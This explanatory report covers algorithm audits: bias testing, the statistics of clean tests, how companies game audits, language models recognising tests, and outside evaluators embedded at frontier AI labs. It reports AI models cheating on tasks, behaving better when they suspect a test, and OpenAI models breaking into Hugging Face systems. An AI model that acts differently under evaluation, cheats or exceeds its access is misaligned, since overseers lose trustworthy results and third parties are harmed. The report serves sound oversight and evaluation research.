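The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. Becker's Hospital Review reported that Black patients in that data had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then built a version that predicted health and cost together. Chicago Booth reports an 86% reduction in bias, while HealthExec reports 84%. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* says the excess fell to about 8,000 conditions, which is consistent with the lower figure.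 These figures come from testing the retrained algorithm on past data, so they don't show how many more Black patients later received help.

### Matched pairs, shifted data and synthetic cases

Both medical studies relied on records of what later happened to thousands of patients. Auditors without such records can create their own test cases.

Auditors can use matched-pair tests, which compare a system's outputs for two inputs that differ in one trait, such as job applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus describe the method in a 2020 article that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a university course reader. Their example is a pair of patient profiles, one with a name common among Americans of Chinese descent and the other with a name common among Americans of African descent. If the system recommends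 the same treatment for both, the name is not the source of any bias. Kusner and Loftus warn that such tests can underestimate discrimination, because few things about a person are as easy to change as a name. For example, a hiring tool could ignore names and still give lower scores to applicants who took several years off to raise children.

An auditor can also alter the data to imitate conditions that the developer's test left out. Epic's new sepsis model, for example, gives no reliable score during a patient's first hour in hospital until a blood count is available. At Michigan, this excluded 30% of sepsis cases from the study by Wong and colleagues. An auditor could delay the blood counts in old records and see how many more patients the model would miss.

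Synthetic cases are useful for testing how a system handles events too rare or dangerous to wait for, such as a chance for an AI agent to sabotage its user's work. A failure on a synthetic case shows that the fault exists, but not how often it occurs in practice, because the auditor decided how many cases of each kind to write.

### An illustration with selection rates

Whether a system passes an audit can depend on the data used to test it. A common test in US employment law is the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 80% rule, under which every group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. The figures below are invented for illustration.

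| Test data | Women who pass | Men who pass | Ratio | Result at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's applicants | 45% | 50% | 0.90 | Passes |
| Auditor's applicants | 36% | 50% | 0.72 | Fails |

Both ratios are correct for the same tool because the developer and the auditor used different samples. The developer may have tested it on recent graduates, while the auditor's sample included older women with gaps in their careers. An employer should rely on the ratio from whichever sample looks more like its own applicants.

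The auditor also needs enough applicants. With 100 women and 100 men, the 95% confidence interval around 0.72 runs from about 0.52 to 1.00, so the failure could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 of each, it runs from about 0.65 to just under 0.80, and the auditor can report the failure with some confidence.

### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose an auditor runs 300 tests and the system passes them all. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is

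(1 − p)ⁿ.

The auditor looks for the largest failure rate p that would still produce no failures at least 5% of the time. For 300 tests, this is about 1%. Statisticians approximate this 95% upper bound with the rule of three, which puts it at roughly 3/n after n tests without a failure. Even with a bound of 1%, a system that handles a million requests a day could be failing 10,000 times a day.

The bound also assumes that the tests are independent samples of real use, so 300 rewordings of one question provide little more evidence than a single test. It also assumes that the system behaves the same way in the test as it does in use.

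Now suppose that the system recognises a share r of the tests and always behaves well on those. It then fails in only (1 − r)p of the tests, and the bound on its failure rate in real use becomes

p < 3 / (n(1 − r)).

| Share of tests recognised | Upper bound after 300 clean tests |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 99% | 100% |

If the system recognises half the tests, the auditor can compensate by running twice as many, but if it recognises nearly all of them, no practical number of extra tests will make the result useful. The auditor also usually doesn't know r, the share of tests the system recognises. Real cases may be worse than the formula suggests, because the most dangerous scenarios are often the least realistic, and the system may recognise exactly those.

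### How a company can game an audit

A company can know it is being audited even if its software can't detect the audit. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) notes that regulators usually have to announce audits in advance. A social media company could switch to a more lenient moderation model during the audit and switch back afterwards. The paper cites two discrepancies that outsiders found at Meta. Data the company had given to scientists was inconsistent, and Facebook's recommendation algorithm behaved differently before and during a study. Neither discrepancy proves that Meta meant to deceive anyone.

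*Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) gives a mathematical definition of an audit that can't be gamed in this way. The auditor asks a set of questions S and estimates some property μ of the model, such as the gap between the rates at which men and women pass. Once the company has answered, it could still swap in any other model that gives the same answers to S. The audit is ε-manipulation-proof if, for every such model h,

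|μ(h) − μ̂| ≤ ε,

where μ̂ is the auditor's estimate. In other words, the answers have to pin down the property so tightly that no swap consistent with them could change it by much. The auditor therefore has to know what kinds of model the company might be using, which is a lot to ask when the system is secret.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues consider a company that lies in its answers to an auditor. The auditor checks whether the answers are fair and whether they are plausible, given what the auditor already knows about the task. They prove that if the company knows how the auditor judges plausibility, it can always choose answers that pass both checks, provided any exist. An auditor therefore cannot rely on public test data against a dishonest company, however good the data is.

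An auditor with private data has a better chance of catching a company that cheats. Suppose the auditor has collected cases with known correct answers and rejects any company that gets too many wrong. The company's best strategy is then to change as few answers as it can while making the totals look fair. Standard methods for making a model fairer do this, so a company can cheat by applying them only to the auditor's questions.

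In the experiments, which used US census records and photographs of celebrities, even models whose answers had not been changed gave wrong answers in about 10% to 20% of cases. The auditor has to allow for that many errors, and a dishonest company can hide its changed answers among them. It could then conceal a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points between two groups. The method also fails if the auditor's own data shows no gap between the groups, because the changes then bring the company's answers closer to what the auditor expects.

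When the researchers increased the audit from 100 questions to 5,000, the gap that a company could hide shrank to zero for recognising smiles, an easy task that models do accurately. Some of the gap remained for the other tasks. These are worst-case results, because they assume that the company can spot every audit question and sees them all before it answers. An auditor whose questions arrive one at a time and look like ordinary traffic is harder to fool.

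### Language models that recognise tests

Even if the company is honest, a language model may itself recognise the audit. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) tested whether 12 models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Its four open models had AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.81, and the leading closed models also scored well above chance. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it studied internally represent the difference between tests and real use. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

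A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted, and even if it does, it may not behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation made it act covertly more often, and adding reasoning about being tested made it do so less often.

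A small experiment from November 2026 suggests that the newest models may be more sensitive to being told they are in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a researcher who writes as peralice (2026) describes giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). The result comes from a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The experiment also told the model that it was in a test, which is different from the model working this out itself.

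Developers have begun to report how often their models recognise tests, but it is harder to find out how this affects the results. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema discusses Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, an AI judge concluded from the model's internal activity that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema complains, Anthropic says little about whether these choices made the model look safer or by how much.

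By the formula above, if a model recognised 43% of tests and behaved perfectly on those, the bound would weaken only from 1% to about 1.8%. That would be tolerable if the other 57% of tests were a fair sample of the dangerous cases, but nobody has shown that they are.

Even a good result can be hard to interpret. OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its release, to see whether it would underperform on purpose. It answered almost everything correctly, but in 52% of samples its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in versions of the task without that threat. The model may have scored well because it would not underperform on purpose, or because it recognized the test.

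### Countermeasures

Private, newly written questions help most against memorisation and against a company that prepares for the test. They help much less against a model that recognises tests by their style. A secure enclave has the same limit, because it hides the questions from the company but not from the model.

More realistic tests can make it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute took records of its own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and recreated the tasks in a test environment. Researchers could then check whether the task or the environment revealed that it was a test. They accept that some tasks will always look suspicious, because models rarely get such high-stakes work in real use. But if a model would be equally suspicious of the same task in real use, the test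 still predicts what it would do there.

Auditors can also directly measure how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour, by running the same test with that awareness raised or lowered. The simplest way is to add a line to the prompt, as peralice did. With internal access, an auditor can instead steer the model by pushing its activations towards those it has in ordinary use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers had trained to add a certain kind of note to its code only during tests. Steering it towards ordinary use made it add the notes less often. The paper also warns against relying on what models say about being tested. In other experiments, the effects of steering varied in size and direction between models, so an auditor would have to check the method on each one.

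For ordinary algorithms, the best protection is probably to compare what the auditor gets with what users get. An auditor can send questions from ordinary accounts without notice and repeat them after the official audit ends. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also want audits to continue after a company has passed.

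## How have outside evaluators worked inside frontier AI companies?

Until 2026, most outside evaluators tested models remotely. Remote testing reveals little about how a developer uses its most capable models in its own research. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise during this internal use, long before a model is released to the public.

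Private documents can fill part of this gap. In March 2026, for example, METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Embedded evaluators can also compare such documents with what they see and hear inside the company, and follow up on anything unexpected.

METR took part in all four engagements below. Three were on site. In the other, which involved four companies, METR worked mainly from models and information the companies supplied.

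| Engagement | Evaluators and time | What they could see | Main limits | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | One METR employee, three weeks | Part of the system that monitors AI agents inside the company | One person, one topic | Anthropic got the full report; METR published a shorter account |
| Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March 2026 | METR, a four-week window | The best internal models, with their reasoning; private information about how each company used AI | Reliance on what the companies reported; any company could leave silently | METR wrote the public report; companies decided which private evidence it could include |
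| OpenAI, July and August 2026 | METR and Redwood Research, six days | About 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries | No queries to the model involved; no direct access to infrastructure data | OpenAI could redact almost any non-public information |
| Anthropic, August to October 2026 | METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people, eleven weeks | Internal data, a private risk report and about 15 interviews | Much of the evidence had several plausible readings | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |

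### Three weeks at Anthropic

GovAI calls METR's visit to Anthropic in March 2026 the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. An Anthropic employee proposed the visit, and one METR employee spent three weeks on site testing some of the tools that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. Anthropic received the full 26-page report, while some METR staff received a redacted version.

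The visit was a one-off, with only a tentative plan for a second. GovAI notes that METR's public account describes no formal way to escalate a concern if Anthropic had declined to act on it. The visit showed that a company could let an outsider test live internal systems. But one person needed three weeks to cover only part of one topic, which suggests that a full audit of a company would take many people.

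### The pilot with four companies

Over roughly the same weeks, METR ran a broader project with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to find out whether AI agents inside these companies could start operating on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the companies' internal use of AI rather than a particular model. METR designed the exercise to be repeated regularly, whether or not a company was about to release anything.

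The process had four steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. It also answered a detailed questionnaire about what the models could do and how the company used and monitored them.
2. METR wrote a separate private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote a single public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. It made minor edits after reading their comments, but did not ask for their approval.

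Some of METR's earlier agreements required it to submit evaluation reports to the company for approval. This time METR reached its own conclusions, though each company decided which of its confidential information METR could publish to support them.

Any company could also leave without public notice until it approved the release of its information. METR offered this option to get companies to join an untested process. All four companies in the report stayed, but a company that expected to look bad could have left without the public knowing it had taken part, so readers cannot infer anything from a company's absence from such a report.

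Companies could redact or anonymise private information, and METR disclosed a redaction only if it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions. The report therefore omits some interesting supporting details without notice. METR also says that its need for good working relationships affected its decisions, including how hard it pushed back on redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness about these compromises makes the conclusions easier to trust. But a regulator or customer could not learn from this report which of the four companies managed the risk best.

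METR's internal rules also restrict its staff. METR says its staff refer to unreleased models by code names such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers on an evaluation can see what the model writes. Staff must base any comments about a company on public information. Outside official communications, the rules also discourage sweeping statements, such as saying that no other company comes close to some ability. Companies would probably not open their systems without such rules, but the rules mean that the outsiders who know most about these companies can say little about them informally.

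### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI models broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI agreed to let METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, investigate the models' behavior.

The investigators planned to spend two days on site. While writing up their findings, they found questions they could not answer with their data, and OpenAI agreed to two more visits, for a total of six days. They asked how OpenAI had put the datasets together and requested a more complete set of transcripts. Under a strict two-day limit, they would have had to publish without these answers.

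The evaluators still lacked some important evidence. They could not query the model involved, so they could not test their explanations by rerunning it in similar conditions. They also had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. They had six days to analyze 1.2 million message-board entries, too many for a small team to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. GovAI estimates that this AI-assisted analysis cost roughly $400,000 in usage credits. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an entire audit at AAL-1, the lowest of their assurance levels, would cost $300,000 to $600,000, so AI usage may become a large part of the cost of an audit.

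OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the scope and terms of the investigation. Readers can therefore always find out what the investigators had permission to do, even if the company removes much of what they found. The published report also describes the investigators' methods, their evidence and how much the redactions mattered.

### How fast Anthropic's research is speeding up

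From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to study how much AI was accelerating the company's own research, a question outsiders could hardly answer without internal data. They interviewed Anthropic staff and studied records of benchmark results, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

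METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment shared this judgement.

The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1, or almost no acceleration, to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its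 models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it redacted this material because it was confidential and could help competitors speed up their own work. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

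Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. A detailed account of what speeds up AI research would help competitors speed up their own, and so might worsen the risk that METR was investigating. But Anthropic could give the same reason for redacting almost any evidence on this subject, including evidence that would embarrass it. METR has seen the redacted material and can judge whether the reason applies, but everyone else has to rely on METR's judgment.

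METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the total could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Nothing in the public version was false, and an evaluator who had seen only that version would have had no grounds for the objection.

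In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for this kind of risk. METR published the review on 5 November, and on 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The timing alone does not show that METR's work led to the announcement.

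### The September commitments

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. METR was already working there at the time. Amodei promised the evaluators ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's risk assessment team. The company could redact information that was commercially sensitive, legally privileged, confidential to a third party or a security risk, but could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable.

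OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed on 12 September by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea, according to GovAI.

On 15 October, Anthropic reported in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. The team has six members, and Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings. It cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026).

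Anthropic also names SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture as evaluators, and says it is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Accenture is a large consulting firm and can probably supply more people than a small nonprofit like METR, but access is useful only to people who know what to look for. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, similarly said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

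### Seven choices in designing an embedded assessment

"Employee-like access" can mean many things, since an employee on one team may see little of what another team does. In September 2026, GovAI set out seven questions for a company and its evaluators to settle before the work begins, and recommended an answer to each. The recommendations focus on the risks of companies using AI agents internally.

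| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; the agents' permissions and security controls; model alignment | All three at least, with other areas such as protection of model weights to follow |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff and documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work; the company explains any refusal |
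| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible period or continuously | Continuously; flexible periods until that is feasible |
| When do they come? | At the company's discretion, on a schedule, after certain events or unannounced | Continuous presence, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agreement on all four in advance |
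| What does the public learn? | Nothing, that a review took place, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months, with narrow redactions; the company publishes its response |
| Who hears about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, an oversight body or a government body | A named senior employee, then the board or another oversight body |

Continuous presence is probably the hardest of these to achieve. GovAI argues for it because companies change their internal models, tools and safeguards so often that the findings of a short visit soon go out of date. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and a US bank regulator keeps examiners on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. AI has far fewer qualified evaluators, though, and those who stay at one company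 cannot work elsewhere. They may also grow too close to the staff they see every day, so GovAI suggests that colleagues who work outside the company periodically review their findings.

A company might reasonably worry that evaluators' notes will end up in court. A US federal court, for example, ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. As long as embedded assessments are voluntary, a company that hosts one takes on a legal risk that its less open competitors avoid. GovAI suggests agreeing in advance that evaluators will tell the company about any legal demand for their records, where the law allows, and will ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. Evaluators also need a promise that the company won't sue them for good-faith work within the agreed scope.

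An exit clause could attract reluctant companies by letting them block the findings, as long as the public learned the purpose and dates of the assessment. This would improve on METR's four-company pilot, which let companies exit silently. But companies would be most likely to use the clause when the findings were bad, and GovAI favours guarantees that a company cannot block publication.

GovAI also wants evaluators to eventually be able to report the most serious unresolved concerns to a government body. It leaves this out of its initial recommendations because companies can still refuse assessments, and they may be less willing to accept one that could lead to a report to the government.

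### OpenAI's first embedded assessments

On 22 September, OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of these principles gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors.

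Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed to spend six weeks from early December reviewing how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also study selected tests, many past transcripts and OpenAI's written safety arguments. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-like access. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access and covers computing costs, but does not pay Transluce.

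Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is serious because the main argument for embedding evaluators is that they can examine risks from such models. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to that committee. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused.

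Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying training, tests and internal use for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

Apollo faces stricter rules on publishing what employees tell it. According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo cannot publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI also approves in advance which employees Apollo can talk to. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve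 OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Employees would therefore find it hard to raise a concern with Apollo without OpenAI knowing.

METR plans to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehaviour that the company's own checks may have missed. It can choose what to investigate within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

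Critics said this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said interviews matter because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

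Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. But OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge, which Mowshowitz takes as a sign that the company may be retreating from the pledge. The accord is less demanding than the pledge, since it only commits companies to working with outside auditors or evaluators. Whether OpenAI has broken the pledge may depend on what happens after the pilots. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a more complete assessment and broader access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

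By early December, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. As a result, Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models could act against users or whether safeguards would detect it, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had negotiated the right to explain the limits of its work publicly, so outsiders learned of the problem months before the pilot was due to end.

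## What keeps an auditor independent of the company it audits?

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI let Apollo tell the public that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, though it did not prevent OpenAI from doing so. Most safeguards for an auditor's independence are specific terms like this, each addressing one way a company can influence its auditor.

### Money, shares and jobs

An auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to go easy on the client. This pressure is strongest for small auditors, because one client can provide much of their income. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, many AI assessors are small and can easily come to depend on the companies they assess.

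Rotation weakens an auditor's incentive to keep the client happy by fixing in advance when the auditor must hand over to someone else. In the United States, for example, the partner who leads the audit of a listed company must step down after five years. The successor looks at everything afresh, but a new team has to learn the company's systems from scratch. Because AI has so few qualified evaluators, frequent rotation could mean that nobody knows a developer well enough to notice what is missing.

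Auditors who own shares in the company they audit can lose money by publishing a bad result, so banning such holdings is an obvious safeguard. Shares can also create a conflict when a competitor owns part of the auditor. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives the example of Goodfire, one of OpenAI's first embedded assessors, in which Anthropic invested in April 2025. The public announcements don't say whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, but a harsh report on OpenAI would suit Anthropic. In their medical guidelines, two American heart associations handle this kind of conflict by letting a panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect.

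Auditors also find it hard to criticise their own advice. A firm that designs a developer's safety procedures and later audits them has to admit its own mistakes if the procedures are bad. The usual safeguard is a ban on selling other services to a company under audit. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, similarly says that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company. This condition is harder for a consulting firm like Accenture to meet than for a research nonprofit.

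Nonprofits can have a milder form of the problem. METR prototyped a way for developers to scale their safeguards with their models' capabilities, and many developers have since adopted policies built on that idea. METR may be better placed to judge whether a company follows such a policy than whether the idea behind it was good.

Individual evaluators may want a job at the company they are evaluating, or may have just left one there. A cooling-off period bars them from moving between auditor and company for a set time. A weaker rule only requires them to disclose past ties. The scientific journal *PNAS*, for example, treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred in the 48 months before a paper's submission. A long cooling-off period would exclude many of the people who know how frontier models work, so it is probably more practical for now to require disclosure and bar evaluators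 from auditing their own recent employers.

### Access, scope and the right to publish

An auditor can refuse a company's money and still depend on its goodwill. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* cites an argument that researchers who rely on industry infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardize their future access, even if nobody censors them. The paper rates how much control evaluators have over their resources. It counts philanthropic grants as fully theirs but credits from a technology provider as only partly theirs, because the provider can withdraw them. By this measure, METR is not fully independent of the developers. It accepts no money from AI companies and no donations made by frontier companies' employees or at their direction, but it uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models.

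Fixed access rights reduce the pressure a company can put on its auditor. The two agree beforehand what the auditor can see, for how long, and on what grounds the company can end the arrangement. The AI Evaluator Forum letter calls for the access that a company's own senior staff would have for a comparable risk assessment, including private conversations with employees. But these rights end with the agreement, and a company that dislikes a report can honour every term and still choose a different auditor next time. Only a law or an outside body that assigns auditors could remove that choice.

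Companies can also avoid an unwelcome finding by keeping the subject out of the audit's scope. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* reports that human rights groups accused Facebook executives of delaying and narrowing an assessment of the company's effects in India. One safeguard is to require disclosure of refused requests. Transluce plans to publish a list of these after its work at OpenAI. Refusing a request can then hurt the company's reputation, and readers can see which questions the auditor could not pursue. But the list can't include anything the auditor didn't know to ask for.

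An auditor's independence depends partly on whether the company can change or suppress its report. METR published two reviews within about two weeks of each other under different terms. The earlier one, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October 2026, disclosed at the top that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes and kept all its conclusions. Anthropic could also redact the later review, on automated research, but METR had the right to say if it did.

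A company's power to veto a review matters even if the company never uses it. Readers of the October review know that Anthropic allowed its publication, but they can't tell from the review alone whether Anthropic would have allowed a more critical one. The AI Evaluator Forum letter would give a company only a limited time to redact, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. It would also let evaluators speak directly to the company's board.

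An auditor who expects an expensive lawsuit after publication may soften a report, even if the company would lose. A safe harbour protects evaluators who work in good faith within agreed rules, either through the company's promise not to sue or through a law that prevents it from suing. Careless auditors should still face some liability, as financial auditors can for false assurance. *Independent Evaluations*, from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, cites a commenter who thought that AI audits under such a liability rule should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. That would reduce auditors' legal risk, but many questions about frontier models don't have yes-or-no answers.

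### Two audits of hiring software

HireVue and pymetrics both sold software for screening job applicants, and both paid outsiders to audit it.

ORCAA, a firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, audited HireVue's ready-made assessments for early-career candidates. HireVue controlled the release of the report, and readers had to accept conditions before downloading it. In January 2021 the company announced that the audit had found its assessments to work as advertised on fairness and bias, and that it was dropping facial analysis. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution objected that the audit covered one narrow use and did not examine the facial analysis for which critics had attacked HireVue. Raji and colleagues also cite criticism that HireVue's focus on fairness drew attention away from harder questions, such as whether its products worked.

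The pymetrics software scored job applicants on how they played simple computer games. The company gave a team at Northeastern University a grant of about $100,000 and access to its source code. The researchers confirmed pymetrics' claim that the software enforced the 80% rule for sex and race. They had the right to publish their findings, and did so in a 2021 paper, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*. Several pymetrics employees, including the chief executive, were co-authors, which gave the company a published paper to show its customers but made the researchers look less independent. The audit did not check whether people who do well at the games also do well at the job.

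Both audits were therefore narrow, and the client paid for both. The main difference is that anyone could read in the pymetrics paper what the researchers had tested, while most people learned about the HireVue audit from HireVue.

An inadequate audit, or one without clear standards, can give false assurance that a company complies with laws or norms, which the German Marshall Fund calls "audit-washing." Google, for example, once submitted a privacy assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against its services during the period covered. The assessors had measured Google against its own goals, which is less demanding than an audit against outside standards.

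A company can engage in audit-washing even when its auditor is honest. HireVue's announcement came close to this by drawing a broad conclusion from a narrow audit, whatever the quality of ORCAA's work. A company can also do it without hiring an auditor. Raji and colleagues describe how the facial recognition company Clearview AI used a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union to claim 100% accuracy across all demographic groups. The claim did not address the legal and ethical problems with how Clearview had collected its photographs.

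Independence alone does not prevent audit-washing. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018, and the auditors' final report in 2020 was scathing. The German Marshall Fund accepts that the auditors were independent but sees a risk of audit-washing, because nothing obliged Facebook to act and there was no standard to compare the audit with. Facebook promised to adopt more of the auditors' proposals, but not all of them.

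### The AEF-1 standard

The main attempt to write these safeguards down for AI is AEF-1, a standard and checklist that the AI Evaluator Forum published on 4 December 2025. The Forum is a network of outside evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance, is the standard's lead author.

Stosz and colleagues argue that a credible evaluation needs adequate access, computing power and time, as well as freedom from the developer's influence. It makes sense to include these requirements in a standard on independence, because a developer can get a reassuring report from an honest evaluator by allowing too little time to find problems. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites Stosz and colleagues on developers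 who demand "razor-thin" turnaround times.

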